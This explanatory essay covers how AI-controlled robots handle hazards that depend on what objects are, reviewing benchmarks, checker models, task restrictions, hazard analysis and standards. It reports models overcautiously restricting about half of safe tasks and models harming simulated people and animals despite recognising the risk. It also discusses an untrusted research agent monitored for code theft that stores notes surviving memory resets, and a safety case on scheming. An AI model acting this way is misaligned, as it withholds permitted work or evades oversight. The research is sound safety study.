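*Hazards of meaning* are dangers that come from what objects are, what state they are in and who is nearby. For example, a robot can put a hot pan on a curtain slowly, gently and at a safe distance from everyone, or pour bleach into a bucket that contains an acidic cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. A guard that measures force and speed would detect nothing unusual in either case.

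*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls protection against such hazards "semantic safety" and describes it as many common-sense constraints that are hard to list in full. Its examples include keeping soft toys off hot stoves and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

Many of these hazards arise when the robot does exactly what someone asked. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating safety as meeting users' intentions, because in safety engineering the intention itself may be the source of harm. For example, an owner who tells a robot to "turn on the stove" may not have noticed the tea towel on the burner.

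### What models know about physical danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure whether models recognise such dangers. Sermanet and colleagues built the first version from hospital injury reports and from photographs to which an image generator had added a danger. They asked models whether an instruction was undesirable and compared the answers with people's judgements. They also gave the models written rules, which they call a robot constitution, and the best set of rules raised agreement to 84.3 per cent.

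Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made the second version harder. It has three parts:

- In 319 written scenarios, the leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was only 74 per cent.
- In 287 generated videos, models had to recognise a developing accident and say when a robot could last have prevented it. Accuracy at recognising risks was 27 percentage points lower than in text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the right moment in 56 per cent of videos.
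- In 164 images, models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as 10 kilograms per arm. They broke the limits in 39 to 75 per cent of cases.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Google DeepMind has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada says measures whether the model directing the robot refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

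These results are weak evidence of how often a robot would cause harm, because a model may answer a question about a danger correctly and then fail to avoid that danger when it controls a robot.

### Tests in which the model has to act

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of that gap. It uses 91 simulated household scenes where the only safe response is to leave the task undone. In one, the instruction was to close a microwave while a cat sat in the path of the door. When asked about the situation, GPT-6 Astra answered that closing the door would be risky, but when it controlled the robot arm, it closed the door and hit the cat, despite having planned to keep clear of it.

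The team gave 12 VLMs three versions of each instruction, for a total of 273 attempts per model. They checked the positions of the simulated objects to decide whether harm had occurred. They also tested eight VLAs in the same scenes. The table gives some of the results. In the remaining attempts, the model failed at the task for some other reason.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when controlling the robot | Caused harm |
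|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| π0.5 (a VLA) | Not asked | 0% | 19.0% |
| π0.5 with extra training | Not asked | 0% | 34.6% |

In about half of the harmful attempts by vision-language models (VLMs), neither the victim nor the hazard appeared in the model's notes. Claude Fable 5.2 usually noticed a danger and tried to work around it, as when it put medicine beside a baby while taking care not to touch the baby. The 12 models did worst on poisoning tasks, refusing only 6.7 per cent and causing harm in 61.1 per cent, probably because putting a closed bottle on a table looks ordinary.

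The VLAs almost never refused. Chang and colleagues explain that VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations of tasks, which include no examples of a robot refusing. The VLAs' harm rates were fairly low only because they failed at most tasks. Extra training on harmless demonstrations made π0.5 more capable, and its harm rate nearly doubled. A company that used a clumsy VLA's record as evidence of safety could no longer rely on that evidence once the robot improved.

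The figures are not estimates of accidents in homes, because Chang and colleagues chose scenes in which obeying always leads to harm, ran everything in simulation and gave the models no safety instructions, which a real product would surely include. Reminding the VLMs that the people and animals were living beings reduced their average harm rate from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent, a real improvement but far too small to support a safety claim.

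Refusing is also often the wrong response. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 image-sequence tasks. Models could proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions, and in the sequences they could also recover from a mistake or call a person. To score, a model had to choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all three in 56.1 per cent of the single-image tasks and 61.5 per cent of the sequence tasks. It never agreed to a harmful request, but it put unnecessary restrictions on 49.2 per cent of the safe single-image tasks.

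Neither test shows whether a robot could physically correct a mistake. Cui and colleagues asked models only to propose a recovery, and Chang and colleagues ended each attempt as soon as harm occurred. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, points out that resetting a simulation is not evidence of physical recovery. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) uses generated video to look for unsafe behaviour without endangering anyone. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, but these covered only five tasks.

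### Restricting jobs and places

Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain for general-purpose models, as carmakers do for driving systems. Without one, Khlaaf argues, nobody can assess the risks, because the model has too many possible applications.

Limiting the kinds of object a robot handles greatly reduces the number of combinations to check. Suppose a home contains 200 kinds of object and the robot can put any one on or in any other. That makes 39,800 combinations, counting a pan on a curtain separately from a curtain on a pan. If each object can also be in one of two states, such as hot or cold, there are 159,200. With only 20 kinds of object, each in one of two states, there are 1,520, which a team could go through in a few days.

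The restriction has to be enforced, though. If the same model decides whether a bottle contains fabric softener or bleach, the safety case again depends on the model's perception. Physical restrictions are stronger. The owner can lock up the cleaning products, and a guard that uses only the robot's position can keep it out of the kitchen. A temperature sensor in the gripper could stop the robot from releasing anything hot except over a metal tray at a known location. Each of these measures turns a hazard that depends on what things are into a condition that a conventional guard can measure, but only if someone has anticipated the hazard.

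Restrictions also remove much of what the owner paid for. A company could start with a few jobs and add others as it analyses them, but the safety case would then cover only the jobs on that growing list, not the general-purpose robot itself.

### A second model as checker

Another remedy is to have a separate model examine each instruction and block the dangerous ones. Chang and colleagues did not test this, but their results allow an estimate. Gemini 3.8 Flash caused harm in 85 of its 273 attempts, yet when asked directly it failed to recognise the risk in only three. If a second copy had been asked first whether each instruction was risky, and every instruction it judged risky had been blocked, at most three harmful attempts would have remained, provided that it gave the same answers. For GPT-6 Luna, harmful attempts would have fallen from 173 to at most 12. These limits hold even if the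 two copies tend to make the same errors.

The estimate leaves out false alarms. Chang and colleagues asked the question only about hazardous scenes, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. Suppose a household robot gets 50 instructions a day, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. A checker that wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe instructions would stop about five safe chores a day and encounter a real danger about once every 20 days. Many owners would switch the checker off. Cui and colleagues' results suggest the true rate could be higher, although they chose scenes with more hazards than most chores involve.

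A checker can also miss a hazard because it checks at the wrong time. Every hazard in Chang and colleagues' scenes was visible from the start, but at home a child may walk in halfway through a task. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes guards that apply formal rules to a robot's plans, because they can block explicit dangers but struggle when the instruction is neutral and the risk develops during the task. By then, stopping the robot may not remove the danger, for example if the stove is already on.

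A model built as a safeguard is not necessarily better at the job either. HomeGuard-8B, developed to identify household risks, got 25.7 per cent of Cui and colleagues' single-image tasks completely right, and proceeded in 19 per cent of the cases that called for some intervention. It is a small model, and the test required more than its developers designed it for.

A checker is therefore worth having, but it supports a safety case only weakly. Even an error rate of 1 per cent on dangerous instructions is ten times the 1 in 1,000 that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with a weak claim.

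### Hazard analysis of the organisation

Engineers who cannot list what a general-purpose model might do can still analyse the people and procedures around it. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius treated an AI company as the system. The company uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for research, and the main loss to prevent is the theft of the company's code. The control structure includes the agent, the models that monitor it, a human auditor and the team that can shut it down.

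Mylius's STPA analysis identifies unsafe control actions that engineers can address. For example, the team may shut the agent down too late, or the agent may store notes in files that survive a memory reset. The analysis was easier because it covered a single loss in a well-described scenario. It also started from an existing list of 18 hazards, so it does not show that STPA can find the hazards of a general-purpose model.

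In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) extended this work with two related methods. They combined public documents from several AI developers into a description of a typical developer, then looked for gaps. The documents named no person or team responsible for four important actions, including pausing the AI and reporting incidents. They named someone who could expand the AI's use but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have assigned these duties internally.

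Robots need the same analysis because several organisations share control of them. One company supplies the model, another builds the robot, and an employer or householder gives the instructions. If the supplier updates the model before the builder has tested it with a new gripper, each may assume the other has checked the combination. Google DeepMind tells prospective users that it has not tested its models on every type of robot and that users are responsible for operating them safely. The builder's safety case therefore has to show who tests each update and who can stop every robot in use.

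### An outside review of a safety case

Developers have begun to write safety cases for general-purpose models, and an outside review of one shows which parts are hardest to supply. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument covers a language model used inside the company, not a robot. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) assesses the argument with Assurance 2.0. The review took six people about four person-months.

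The reviewers found that the safety case did not clearly define the system it covered, leaving open whether this was only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It had no quantitative targets for reducing risk. It also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

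Because of these gaps, no one can judge whether the evidence is sufficient. A test record of 3,000 hours may be ample for one target and almost worthless for another. The reviewers also disputed a central premise, that an AI would need great stealth to cause severe harm. In 2012, without any concealment, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

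The reviewers held the document to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for that purpose or meant it as research. They praised it for stating its argument unusually explicitly, and noted that supporting analyses might exist unpublished. Bloomfield helped create the method they used. Even so, the missing items are basic, and a robot company could supply some of them more easily. A robot has a known weight, reach and top speed, and existing standards set limits for contact. The company would still have trouble setting a target for hazards of meaning, because nobody has measured how often they arise in ordinary homes.

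### Rules for the machines

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. Part 2 now includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. The standard refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is safe with a sponge may be dangerous with a blade. This approach is sound, but it assumes that someone knows the application. A company installing a robot that accepts any spoken instruction cannot assess every tool and workpiece in advance.

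ISO 10218 also applies to industrial settings, not homes. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) criticises current standards for focusing too narrowly on hardware. The criticism is fair for hazards of meaning, but the contact limits still work when a VLA controls the arm because they focus on hardware.

ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. The older rules rely heavily on removing power in an emergency, which is the wrong response for a humanoid standing over someone because it could fall on them.

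The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and covers both household and industrial machines. An independent body will have to assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning if they perform safety functions. A learned person detector that triggers the brakes could fall into this category. A VLA probably would not if it only moves the arm and a conventional guard protects people. The wording leaves unclear whether a network that stopped learning before the robot went on sale counts as self-evolving.

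The regulation's most demanding rule for general-purpose robots is that control systems of this kind must not make a machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A manufacturer can define the movement space with a map and enforce it with a position sensor. To define the task, the manufacturer has to decide which instructions the robot will refuse. A definition as broad as "household chores" would still allow the robot to put a hot pan on a curtain.
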